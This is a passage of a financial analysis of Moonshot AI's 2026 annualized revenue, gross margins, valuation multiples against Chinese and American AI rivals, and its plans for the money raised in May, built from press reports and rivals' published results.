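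Sources disagree on whether ARR passed $200 million in April or May. The Shanghai Securities News, relayed by 华尔街见闻, reported May. April is more likely, because Huafeng was already using the figure a week into May. Bloomberg also gave April in a July report, carried by The Straits Times as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The discrepancy may arise because a company can only add up April's revenue once the month is over.

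Some outlets misunderstood what the number measured. Verdict reported $200 million in April alone, which would mean an ARR of $2.4 billion, more than the company hopes to reach by the end of 2026. The Russian business magazine Inc. made a subtler mistake when it reported that annual subscription revenue had exceeded $200 million as of April. That makes a monthly rate sound like a year of completed sales, and it counts the API business as subscriptions.

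### From $100 million to $1 billion

The later figures came indirectly from Moonshot itself. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) cites someone at an institution close to the company, who said Moonshot told prospective investors in June that ARR had passed $300 million in the middle of that month. In September, Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot had told investors that ARR topped $1 billion in August. The sources also gave an internal forecast of $2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026).

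| Date in 2026 | ARR | Equivalent per month | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | over $100 million | $8.3 million | Unnamed people; Wang Xinyu |
| April | over $200 million | $16.7 million | Huafeng; Wang Xinyu |
| Mid-June | over $300 million | $25 million | Moonshot to investors, through unnamed people |
| August | over $1 billion | $83 million | Moonshot to investors, through unnamed people |
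| December (forecast) | $2 billion | $167 million | Unnamed people |

ARR doubled within two months in the spring, then grew by half over about the next two months. It more than tripled by August, after Moonshot released K3 in July. A projection made in June could reasonably have shown growth continuing to slow.

Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media on 18 July that ARR had grown several-fold since the release of K3, according to 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面估值衝1.6兆元 拚明年首季在港IPO*. The company had announced the model only a day or two earlier, so the claim must have been based on a few days of sales at most, at the height of public interest. Such a claim is good evidence of a rush of customers but doesn't help much in predicting revenue over the following year.

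The figures published since then appear to repeat the August one. In October, 联合早报's *月之暗面估值达500亿美元 拟明年初赴港上市* gave ARR as "currently" $1 billion, and finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026) dated that level to the start of the month. But 联合早报 attributed the number to earlier statements by people familiar with the matter, and in mid-November wallstreet-online, citing the Wall Street Journal, again dated the $1 billion to August. The October reports are therefore weak evidence that growth had stopped for more than a month, and no evidence of progress towards $2 billion. To get there from $1 billion in August, Moonshot would have to grow by about 19 percent a month for four months.

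### Who was paying?

According to 李, the API brought in more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue by June, and its share was still rising. At an ARR of $300 million, that means the API brought in at least $17.5 million a month, more than the whole company did in April. Subscriptions and everything else brought in at most $7.5 million a month. In May, Huafeng mentioned subscriptions and the API together without giving their shares, so the split of the $200 million is unknown.

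Huang Zhenxin (黄震昕), who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said in a speech that API revenue and the number of paying users overseas had both grown by 400 percent, to five times their earlier level. 李 reports the remark without a starting date, but it would be consistent with growth since early March. In that case, annualized API revenue would have risen from $42 million in March, 42 percent of the total, to $210 million in June, while other revenue would have risen only from $58 million to $90 million. With a different starting date, growth could have been much slower or faster.

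Most of the growth seems to have come from abroad. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, and that more than 70 percent of new users after the K3 launch came from outside China. It also says the Kimi app's monthly audience had fallen by 55 percent, from over 20 million to about 9 million, by the end of 2025. If both claims are right, revenue took off soon after the app's audience shrank. That is possible because developers abroad can spend a lot through the API without opening the app, and most of the people who left had probably never paid.

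CnTechPost reports that after the release of K2.5, some corporate customers were so short of capacity that they offered spending commitments and prepaid guarantees in the tens of millions of dollars. Such commitments make API revenue more dependable, but they could also distort ARR. If a customer paid $10 million in advance and Moonshot counted it all as that month's revenue, multiplying by twelve would add $120 million to ARR. Under normal accounting, Moonshot would count the money only as the customer used the service. Moonshot has not published its definition of ARR, so it is unclear how it treats prepayments.

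### Twenty days against the whole of 2025

According to a widely repeated claim, Kimi earned more in the roughly 20 days after K2.5 launched than in all of 2025. That comparison depends as much on how low revenue was in 2025 as on how high it was in 2026.

A company with an ARR of $100 million takes in about $5.5 million in 20 days ($100 million × 20 ÷ 365). Moonshot reached that rate only in early March, so it probably took in less during the 20 days from late January. If the claim covers all of the company's revenue, Moonshot's 2025 revenue was probably less than about $5.5 million. MiniMax (2026) reported $79.0 million for the same year. Longport reports that one of Zhipu's business lines brought in 366 million yuan, or 50.4 percent of the company's revenue, which implies a total of about 726 million yuan, or $107 million.

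These sales seem too low for a company with a well-known chatbot and a popular API. 龙 connects the claim to data from Stripe, an American payments company, which suggests that the claim covers only sales through Stripe. Customers in China more often pay with Alipay or WeChat Pay, so much of Moonshot's domestic revenue in 2025 could be missing. Annual subscriptions could also explain part of the gap. Someone who pays $120 for a year adds $120 to that day's payments but only $10 to monthly revenue, so payments in those 20 days may have been well above $5.5 million.

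Moonshot has not published a revenue total for 2025, so the safest conclusion is that its sales through Stripe were very small before K2.5.

The growth rates for orders point the same way. According to 龙, the number of payment orders from individual subscribers rose by more than 8,000 percent in January from the month before, and by over 120 percent more in February. Together these make a 178-fold increase. Suppose, with an invented starting point, that there were 1,000 orders in December:

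- January: 1,000 × 81 = 81,000 orders
- February: 81,000 × 2.2 = 178,200 orders

At $20 an order, February's sales would be about $3.6 million. If there were only 100 orders in December, February's sales would be $360,000. The percentages are the same in both cases, and a service that already had many paying customers could hardly have produced them.

### Is metered revenue recurring?

ARR is a metric from the subscription office software business. 钛媒体's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* argues that it is useful for valuing a company if customers keep renewing, find it costly to switch, and cost almost nothing extra to serve. Each of these conditions is hard for an API business to meet. Customers pay for the tokens they use, so they can halve their spending overnight without cancelling anything. Many connect to several developers' models and move work between them. Each additional request also uses computing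 power that the developer must pay for.

Calling such revenue "recurring" is therefore a choice. 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* points out that companies also use ARR to mean "annualized run rate", which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The two may hardly differ for a software company with stable subscriptions, but "annualized run rate" is more accurate for Moonshot, which gets over 70 percent of its revenue from the API. "Recurring" still has some basis, because a company that has built a product on Kimi will probably send requests next month too, and thousands of customers whose usage rises and falls at different times can add up to a fairly steady total.

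Annualized revenue also depends on the period a company multiplies. MiniMax's management said in August that its ARR exceeded $800 million, and later acknowledged that this was one week's revenue multiplied by 52. An ARR of $800 million equals $66.7 million a month, but MiniMax's revenue in the first half of the year was $116.6 million, or $19.4 million a month. Zhipu published both monthly and weekly calculations. Its August revenue multiplied by 12 was about $1.6 billion, while its revenue from the last week of August multiplied by 52 was more than $2 billion, a quarter higher.

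Moonshot could be using either method. Its $1 billion annualized figure in August might be based on a month with $83 million of revenue or a week with $19 million. The Financial Times wrote that month that AI companies' annualized figures were becoming hard to compare because usage fluctuates and companies choose different periods. In November, Kieron Poon of the fund manager Aberdeen Investments told Bloomberg that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI might ease investors' concern about the transparency of ARR, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

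Price cuts can reduce ARR even if customers stay. On 11 September Moonshot released K2.8 Preview, which was nearly as capable as K3 at half the price, according to DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026). If 70 percent of August's $1 billion ARR came from K3 API use, and customers then moved half of that use to the cheaper model, ARR would fall by $175 million for the same number of tokens. Moonshot presumably expected lower prices to attract enough new use to make up for this.

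### One rate, three different years

The example below starts from the April figure of $16.7 million a month and shows sales over the next twelve months if monthly revenue shrinks, stays the same or grows.

| Monthly change after April | Revenue in the twelfth month | Sales over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10 percent | $4.7 million | $108 million |
| No change | $16.7 million | $200 million |
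| Grows by 10 percent | $52.3 million | $392 million |

Every row starts with ARR of $200 million, but sales in the best case are more than three and a half times those in the worst. Over the following months, Moonshot grew faster than the rate in the bottom row, so the April figure was too low as a forecast.

ARR is also far above what a company growing this fast has earned so far. Dividing each ARR figure by 12, and assuming May was halfway between April and June, gives revenue of about $71 million for March to June. January and February must each have been below March's $8.3 million, so revenue for the first half of 2026 was roughly $80 million. MiniMax earned more than that in the same six months.

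The same method gives a rough total for 2026:

- January to June: $80 million
- July, halfway between June and August: $54 million
- August to December, if ARR climbs steadily to $2 billion: $607 million
- August to December, if ARR stays at $1 billion: $417 million

So Moonshot would sell about $740 million of services in 2026 if it met its target, and about $550 million if it stopped growing in August. Its revenue for the year is likely to be well under half of the $2 billion in a headline about "$2 billion annualized sales in 2026", which readers could mistake for a forecast of that revenue. These estimates assume that each ARR figure is twelve times a month's revenue, and they would be too high if Moonshot calculated ARR from its best weeks.

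### What does it cost to earn $200 million?

ARR excludes costs, and little is known about Moonshot's costs. The company had only about 300 full-time employees at the end of July, according to 钛媒体, so it probably spends less on salaries than on computing. A shortage of computing capacity forced Moonshot to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch.

Subscriptions and API sales expose Moonshot to different risks. A subscriber pays the same fee however much computing power they use. *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), suggests that a heavy user's computing might cost more in a day than the 59 yuan ($9) price of a month's subscription. This estimate doesn't come from Moonshot's accounts, but flat fees do create this problem. API revenue rises with use, and the profit depends on the difference between the price of a token and the cost of producing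 it.

Bloomberg found loan records from August that described Moonshot as renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, worth 432 million yuan (about $64 million), according to 联合早报. These are the most specific documents about Moonshot's computing, but Moonshot questioned their accuracy and said it had no current business with the servers' owner and knew nothing of the loans. After Bloomberg asked about the records in November, the loan database no longer mentioned Moonshot. The $64 million is the value of the servers, and the rent is unknown. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips each, so 32 would hold about 256 chips, a little more than 1 percent of the roughly 20,000 that Moonshot reportedly uses through Alibaba.

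Rivals' accounts are a better guide. A company's gross profit is its revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for these companies includes the computing power that answers customers' requests. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Research, including the training of new models, comes out of what is left. The table combines MiniMax's annual results, Longport's summary of Zhipu's, and the half-year figures in 钛媒体. (Hong Kong requires an audit of the annual figures only.)

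| Company and period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79.0 million | $20.1 million | 25.4% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $116.6 million | $20.8 million | 17.8% |
| Zhipu, 2025 | about 726 million yuan | 297 million yuan | about 41% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 252 million yuan | 26.4% |

MiniMax had far more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but only slightly more gross profit. Its adjusted net loss, which leaves out certain accounting items, was $250.9 million for all of 2025 and $293 million for the first half of 2026. Research spending in that half more than doubled from a year earlier, to $296.9 million, largely because of the cloud computing the company rented for training.

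Zhipu is more useful for judging Moonshot because 钛媒体 gives a separate margin for its API business, which had recently turned positive and reached 24.6 percent in the first half of 2026. Yet Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50 percent to 26.4 percent over the same year, because API sales were growing much faster than its more profitable work. Nearly three quarters of its 2025 revenue had come from models installed on customers' premises. Its operations used 3.37 billion yuan of cash in the half-year, about three and a half times its revenue.

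An API business can have a much higher gross margin. DeepSeek's was 82.9 percent on its API and 44.6 percent overall in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information that 聯合新聞網 relays. The overall margin is presumably lower because DeepSeek also pays to run a free chatbot, an expense Moonshot has too. DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan in those months, on revenue of 475 million. According to the same report, OpenAI's margin was 39 percent in the first quarter, and Anthropic expected its own to rise from 40 percent in 2025 to 63 percent in 2026.

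Moonshot's margin could lie anywhere in this range. Its models activate few of their parameters for each token, which should keep costs down, and K3 sold at higher prices than most Chinese models. Against that, Moonshot has no data centres to match those of the large cloud companies and rents scarce chips. With the margins of three rivals, $200 million of revenue would leave these amounts:

- MiniMax's overall margin, 17.8 percent: $36 million
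- Zhipu's API margin, 24.6 percent: $49 million
- DeepSeek's API margin, 82.9 percent: $166 million

The licence fees that Moonshot began seeking with K3 could improve its position. If a cloud company sells $100 worth of K3 usage and passes on 30 percent, Moonshot gets $30 and pays nothing for the computing. If Moonshot makes the same sale itself at Zhipu's margin, its ARR rises by more than three times as much, but it keeps only $24.60. DoNews reports that K3 became available on Amazon's platform under a revenue-sharing deal on 18 September, too late to affect any figure in the ARR series.

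At the time of the May round, Moonshot's gross profit probably could not cover the cost of developing its next models. MiniMax spent about $11.4 million a week on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Moonshot's gross profit from a year of $200 million in revenue would fund a little over four weeks of research if it had Zhipu's API margin, and between 14 and 15 weeks if it had DeepSeek's.

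## Why did the price more than quadruple, and was it high?

Moonshot AI's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $20 billion in May 2026. Nearly all of the rise came before mid-March, while sales of the Kimi models were growing quickly and the shares of two listed rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, were rising sharply. Moonshot's annualized recurring revenue (ARR) then doubled, but its valuation hardly changed. The May investors still paid about 100 times ARR, which was less than Zhipu's shareholders were paying but roughly three to five times the multiples of OpenAI and Anthropic.

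### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

Moonshot began talking to investors again in late January, about a month after the Series C. By 17 February it was seeking a $10 billion valuation, and Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital and other existing shareholders had committed more than $700 million, according to Bloomberg Law. A week later, a DoNews headline gave a range of $10 billion to $12 billion. On 14 March, Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* reported that the company wanted up to $1 billion more. That fundraising was still open on 26 March, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026).

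| Date | Valuation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $4.3 billion | Series C of $500 million becomes public |
| 17 February 2026 | $10 billion | Existing shareholders have committed over $700 million |
| 24 February | $10–12 billion | Press reports on the early 2026 rounds |
| 14 March | about $18 billion | Moonshot seeks up to $1 billion |
| 7 May | over $20 billion | Huafeng Capital discloses a round of about $2 billion |

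龙 reports that the valuation rose from $10 billion to about $18 billion over three rounds completed in January and February. But $18 billion was still only an asking price in mid-March, so this account probably conflates the completed rounds with the next one.

Jiang (2026), in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*, notes that Huafeng, the source of the May figure, later removed the deal's details from its WeChat post. It is not known why, but the removal gives little reason to doubt the price, since Bloomberg's own sources also put it at $20 billion.

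The price of a share rose less than the headline valuation, which includes the new investors' cash. With $10 billion and $12 billion as the post-money values of the two $700 million rounds, the steps from each post-money value to the next pre-money value are:

- Series C to the first $700 million: $4.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or 2.16 times
- first to second $700 million: $10 billion to $11.3 billion, or 1.13 times
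- second $700 million to May: $12 billion to $18 billion, or 1.5 times

Multiplied together, these come to about 3.7, so someone who put $100 into the Series C would have held shares worth about $370 in May. That is still a very large gain for just over four months, and more than half of it, in percentage terms, came in the first step.

### Was the May price really a March price?

The May round valued Moonshot's existing shares at about $18 billion, the same figure the company had asked for in March. If the March figure was also pre-money, the share price did not change in the eight weeks between the two reports. If it was post-money and included the $1 billion Moonshot wanted to raise then, the existing shares were worth $17 billion in March and rose by 6 percent.

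The prices match and LatePost's list of rounds has no separate $1 billion entry, which suggests that the March talks grew into the May round. On 7 May Bloomberg still wrote only that Moonshot had "sought" the $1 billion. Bloomberg had called the March fundraising an expansion of the earlier round, which would make Meituan's a new one. But a fundraising can get a new name when a new lead investor arrives, and in March it was not yet clear who would take part.

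If the talks continued in this way, Moonshot sold about twice as much stock as it had planned, at the price it had originally asked. It may have preferred more cash to a higher valuation, or investors may have refused to go higher. Terms agreed in March could also have held until the contracts were ready. In each case, the price was set before the April ARR of $200 million, which made it look more reasonable.

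### Revenue and the multiple

A valuation is ARR times a multiple, so a price can rise because a company sells more or because investors pay more for each dollar of sales. From March to May the two moved in opposite directions:

| | Valuation | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March, asking price | $18 billion | $100 million | 180 |
| Early May, post-money | $20 billion | $200 million | 100 |
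| Early May, pre-money | $18 billion | $200 million | 90 |

Revenue doubled while the valuation rose 11 percent, so the multiple fell by almost half. Both ARR figures are minimums, so the true multiples were a little lower.

The same split doesn't work well for the first part of the rise, because Moonshot's ARR in December 2025 is unknown. At 180 times ARR, a $4.3 billion company would have had ARR of $24 million, or $2 million a month. Moonshot was probably earning less. One of Bloomberg's sources said in March that its monthly sales had passed its revenue for the whole of 2025, and ARR of $100 million is only $8.3 million a month. (This may be the same claim that others tied to payments through Stripe, in which case it leaves out some of the 2025 revenue.)

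So the multiple was probably even higher in December than in March. But a third of the $4.3 billion valuation was cash that Moonshot already held, and the rest was a bet on its researchers and its next model, so the multiple doesn't mean the Series C investors thought a dollar of Kimi's sales was worth several hundred dollars.

### What pushed the price up?

The timing fits the idea that sales drove the price, because the price rose once investors could see the sales. Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January. Earlier that month, CNBC's sources said Moonshot was close to a deal at $4.8 billion, and three weeks after the release it was asking for $10 billion. ARR passed $100 million in early March, and within about two weeks the asking price was $18 billion. Revenue then doubled from March to April at best, although Cathay Innovation's *Behind the Term Sheet* says it doubled every month. Monthly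 doubling from $200 million in April would have produced $800 million in June, but Moonshot reported a little over $300 million.

But sales alone do not determine whether a company with $100 million of ARR is worth $2 billion or $18 billion. Investors needed companies to compare Moonshot with, and from January they had Zhipu and MiniMax. Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions* put Zhipu at about $9 billion and MiniMax at about $14 billion just after their listings. By mid-March, both had traded at $30 billion to $40 billion.

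Moonshot's valuation stayed at a fairly steady fraction of these companies' values, as it should have if buyers were pricing it by comparison with them. The $4.3 billion valuation in December was 37 percent of the two companies' average value after listing. The figure was about 51 percent in March and 45 percent in early May. With three observations this could be a coincidence, and the December price predates the listings. But investors routinely price private companies by comparison with listed ones, and there were hardly any other listed companies to use.

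The two explanations also overlap. Bloomberg attributed part of the enthusiasm to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026. An agent works through a task in many steps and can use far more tokens than a conversation, so OpenClaw's popularity increased model developers' sales and made their shareholders more optimistic. Moonshot was among the first to offer its own version, Kimi Claw. In February, Chinese models overtook American ones in tokens processed on the marketplace OpenRouter, led by MiniMax's M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, according to another DoNews headline. The same boom could have lifted both Moonshot's revenue and its rivals' shares, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the price.

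DeepSeek's fundraising came too late to explain the rise. The Information (2026) reported on 17 April that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. By then, Moonshot had been seeking an $18 billion valuation for about five weeks. If either company influenced the other at that stage, Moonshot more likely influenced DeepSeek, because its price made $10 billion look low for a more famous competitor.

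By 6 May, DeepSeek was discussing a valuation of about $45 billion, more than double the figure two weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. This could have helped Moonshot sell an extra $1 billion of shares, since $20 billion would have looked cheap by comparison. It is also evidence that enthusiasm for the whole sector was pushing prices up, because DeepSeek had little revenue and no sales surge like Moonshot's to justify doubling its price in two weeks.

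Investors also hoped that Moonshot would go public, but this was not new. DoNews headlines in November and December 2025 already mentioned a plan to list in the second half of 2026, when the company's valuation was about $4 billion. Yang Zhilin then told staff that there was no hurry to list. News of talks with the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs came in late March, after Moonshot had asked for a valuation of $18 billion.

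The amount a listing might fetch had changed in between. An investor in May might have seen an even chance that Moonshot would list at $33 billion, MiniMax's value. At the $20 billion price, that investor would break even on average if Moonshot was worth just $7 billion otherwise, ignoring dilution and the time the money was tied up. Hopes of a listing therefore mattered mainly because Zhipu and MiniMax had done so well.

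Fear of missing out is the hardest explanation to test. It should lead investors to accept higher prices without new information and to ask for more shares than a company wants to sell. There is some evidence of this excess demand. DoNews reported that the Series C was oversubscribed, Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot opened the January talks to satisfy investor demand, and the planned $1 billion became $2 billion. However, people close to a deal have an incentive to describe it as popular. And if investors had been competing intensely for shares, the share price would probably have risen between March and May, especially with revenue doubling.

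The listed rivals probably had the most influence on the price, while Kimi's sales persuaded investors that Moonshot belonged in the same group. A multiple of 180 would have been very hard to defend without the listings, but Moonshot also needed the sales, because it was otherwise a well-funded laboratory with a shrinking chatbot audience.

### Prices in early May

Zhipu and MiniMax had closing market values of $55.9 billion and $33 billion on 7 May, the day Huafeng disclosed Moonshot's round, according to the TechCrunch article reposted by iAfrica. The revenue figures available for them are from earlier months. Zhipu said its API business had reached ARR of $250 million in March, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), a summary of its results call. MiniMax's management gave ARR of more than $150 million in February, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million*,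 while Sacra gives about $400 million for April.

DeepSeek had not yet sold any shares. Bloomberg's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) relayed a valuation of about $45 billion, and Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) put it at up to $50 billion. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says*, the company took in about $70 million from January to July, equivalent to $120 million a year. The American figures come from funding announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026).

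| Company | Value | Annualized revenue | Multiple | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $20 billion, 7 May | $200 million, April | 100 | Huafeng |
| Zhipu | $55.9 billion, 7 May | $250 million, March, API only | 224 | iAfrica; Dolphin Research |
| MiniMax | $33 billion, 7 May | $150 million, February | 220 | iAfrica; KrASIA |
| MiniMax, later revenue | $33 billion, 7 May | $400 million, April | 83 | iAfrica; Sacra |
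| DeepSeek | $45–50 billion, talks on 6 May | $120 million, average for January–July | 375–417 | Bloomberg; Reuters; The Standard |
| OpenAI | $852 billion, 31 March | $24 billion, March | 36 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | $965 billion, 28 May | $47 billion, May | 21 | Anthropic |

Zhipu's multiple is overstated because the $250 million leaves out revenue from the models it installs on customers' own machines. The API and cloud platform brought in 26.3 percent of its 2025 revenue of $104.8 million, so its other sales came to about $77 million. If those sales continued at the same rate, Zhipu's total revenue was about $327 million a year and its multiple was about 171.

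For MiniMax, the $400 million looks too high. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the half-year. If the first three months averaged February's $12.5 million, April to June brought in $79 million, or about $26 million a month. That is $316 million a year, which gives a multiple of 104. The April figure may come from an unusually good week.

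On this reckoning, Moonshot cost about as much per dollar of revenue as MiniMax and considerably less than Zhipu. Using the February figure for MiniMax would make Moonshot look much cheaper than both. There was a case for some discount, because buyers of Moonshot's shares could not easily resell them and Bloomberg considered the company behind both rivals in turning its technology into sales.

Moonshot looks much more expensive when compared on 2025 sales. Zhipu's value on 7 May was 533 times its 2025 revenue, and MiniMax's was 418 times. (In mid-May, *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*, by Yu and Vishnoi, gave ratios of slightly over 600 for MiniMax and 410 for Zhipu, but these fit the companies' market values only if they are swapped.) To match even Zhipu's ratio, Moonshot would have needed 2025 revenue of about $38 million. Its revenue that year was probably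 far lower, since its monthly sales reached $8.3 million only in March 2026, after an enormous increase in orders. Buyers were paying for a few months of growth, and a comparison based on ARR assumes that those months were typical of what would follow.

Anthropic's multiple depends just as much on the dates. As of early May, its last completed round was February's, at $380 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026). Dividing that by the $30 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in April gives a multiple of less than 13. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 29 April that investors were offering to invest at a valuation of over $900 billion, which gives at least 30. The round announced on 28 May is the best one to use because its price and revenue come from the same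 month.

### How good is a price set by 5 percent of the shares?

The comparison with Zhipu and MiniMax is the best argument that $20 billion was reasonable, but very few of their shares could be traded. HSBC analysts cited by Yu and Vishnoi estimated that only 5 percent of MiniMax's shares and 4 percent of Zhipu's were available to trade. Most of the other owners had agreed not to sell until July or later. At 7 May prices, the tradable shares were worth about $1.7 billion at MiniMax and $2.2 billion at Zhipu, so trading in less than $4 billion of stock set the two companies' combined valuation of $89 billion.

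Prices rise when many people want to own a Chinese AI company and few shares are for sale. Lee reports in *From scarcity to execution* that Xiong Wei, an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, made this point about large-model developers in general. Sceptics would normally push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But with so few shares to borrow, shorting MiniMax cost around 39 percent of the shares' value a year, compared with 0.25 percent for an ordinary stock. A short seller who was sure that MiniMax was overpriced by a third would still have lost money if the correction took a year.

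Moonshot's own plans could also weaken the comparison. HSBC's analysts expected listings by competitors to reduce the premium that investors paid for scarcity, and Moonshot was one of the companies preparing to list. So an investor who bought at $20 billion because MiniMax was worth $33 billion was counting on a price that Moonshot's arrival on the exchange might lower. (Zhipu and MiniMax did lose about half their value in the two weeks to 12 June, before those rival listings, as Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported.)

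Investors paying prices like these are assuming years of rapid growth. Analysts expected MiniMax's revenue to rise from $79 million in 2025 to $219 million in 2026, according to Jain (2026). Its market value on 7 May was about 150 times the 2026 forecast. For that value to equal 20 times annual revenue, MiniMax would need revenue of about $1.65 billion a year, seven and a half times the 2026 forecast.

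### Margins and switching

A dollar of revenue is worth less to shareholders if most of it goes on computing. By the time of the May round, MiniMax and Zhipu had published their results for 2025. MiniMax's gross margin was 25.4 percent, and Zhipu's was 18.9 percent on its cloud API, the part of its business most like Moonshot's. Moonshot's own margin is unknown, but the choice of margin changes the picture a great deal:

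| Company | Gross margin used | Price as a multiple of annualized gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 18.9%, Zhipu's API | 529 |
| Moonshot | 25.4%, MiniMax | 394 |
| Moonshot | 82.9%, DeepSeek's API | 121 |
| OpenAI | 39%, first quarter of 2026 | 91 |
| Anthropic | 63%, its forecast for 2026 | 33 |

Moonshot's valuation is about five times as high as Anthropic's relative to revenue, but 12 times as high relative to gross profit if Moonshot's margin matches MiniMax's. Its ratio of valuation to gross profit comes near OpenAI's only if its margin is close to DeepSeek's API margin, and investors in May had no published accounts showing that a Chinese developer could achieve such a margin.

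Margins can improve. Zhipu's API margin was only 3.4 percent in 2024. Zhipu told investors that it had raised its API prices by 83 percent since December and that demand had grown faster afterwards. While computing capacity is scarce, developers can charge more and still keep their customers.

That may not last, because customers can move between models easily. DeepSeek's weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew about 34-fold between early January and late July 2026, and then by another 65 percent in a single week, according to Sacra. Developers took up Kimi K2.6 within weeks in the spring, when it was the second most used model on the platform, but they could leave just as quickly.

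Moonshot's customers could also save a lot by leaving. In July, a million output tokens cost $15 on Kimi K3, $4.40 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 on DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash was using the older Kimi K2.6 for its simpler work. Customers that already sort their tasks by difficulty will probably try a cheaper model on the simple ones. Moonshot could keep them by cutting prices, but that would reduce its margin.

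In February, Mak predicted this sort of price war in *China's AI labs careen towards EV-style crunch*. Alibaba had just spent more than $400 million on giveaways to attract users to its Qwen chatbot. Mak compared Zhipu and MiniMax with the electric-car maker Nio, which listed in 2018 at about six times the previous year's sales. Nio's shares rose tenfold and then fell by more than 90 percent as manufacturers cut prices and their losses grew.

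The comparison with Nio is more useful as a warning about competition than as a forecast. A car maker needs new factories to multiply its output, while Moonshot doubled its sales within two months using rented chips. But renting chips also makes it easier for competitors to expand. Nio listed at six times sales, so it needed much less growth to justify its price than Moonshot did at 100 times ARR.

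### How soon does 100 become 20?

The case for the price depends on growth. At a constant valuation, the multiple falls from 100 to 20 once ARR has multiplied by five. If ARR grows by a fraction g each month, this takes ln 5 ÷ ln(1 + g) months:

| Monthly growth in ARR | Months until $20 billion is 20 times ARR |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 41% (doubling every two months) | 5 |

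A multiple of 100 is therefore much less extreme for a company growing at 20 percent a month than for one growing at 20 percent a year, which would need almost nine years to bring it down to 20. Moonshot reached ARR of $1 billion in August, four months after April, so it grew faster than every rate in the table. But much of that growth came from the release of K3 in July, and the May investors could not have known how well K3 would sell. From April to mid-June, ARR grew by a little over 20 percent a month. At that rate the multiple would have fallen to 20 around the end of the year.

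Part of the $20 billion valuation was cash. Moonshot held at least $1.4 billion at the end of 2025 and raised about $3.4 billion in the first five months of 2026. It had spent some of this by May, so it probably held between $2 billion and $4.8 billion after receiving the money from this round. Excluding that cash, investors valued the business at 76 to 90 times ARR. This adjustment is useful, although Moonshot was raising the money to spend it.

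If ARR rose to $1 billion and the multiple fell to 20, Moonshot would still be worth $20 billion and the May investors would have earned nothing. To make 25 percent a year for three years, they would need a valuation of about $39 billion. At 20 times ARR, that requires ARR of $1.95 billion, nearly ten times the April figure. ARR would have to more than double every year, and grow somewhat faster if Moonshot sold new shares in the meantime.

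In May 2026 that was a plausible bet, since ARR had just doubled in less than two months, but it left little room for error. If ARR grew only fivefold in three years, to $1 billion, the investors would break even at a valuation of 20 times ARR and lose half their money at 10 times.

Anthropic was growing about as fast as Moonshot, but its investors paid much less for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion on 12 February, had passed $30 billion by 6 April and passed $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). That revenue more than tripled in about three months, roughly the time Moonshot took to grow from $100 million to $300 million. Moonshot's smaller size left it more room to keep growing, and a small company can multiply its sales by winning a few large customers. But Moonshot's valuation in May was about 2 percent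 of Anthropic's, while its revenue was 0.4 percent of Anthropic's.

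## What was the money for?

Moonshot AI has not published a budget for the $2 billion it raised in May 2026. Its earlier plans and events after the round closed suggest that most of the money was for computing power, to serve Kimi K3 customers and prepare for K3's successor. The money arrived too late to pay for much of K3's training.

### The letter of December 2025

Yang Zhilin described the company's plans in a letter to staff on 31 December 2025, the day the Series C became public. Moonshot would get more GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, and use them to speed up work on K3. Yang wanted to train K3 with at least ten times as much "effective" computation as before. That measure includes gains from better methods, so a method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic doubles the effective computation. According to TechNode, the aim was to match the world's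 best models in 2026.

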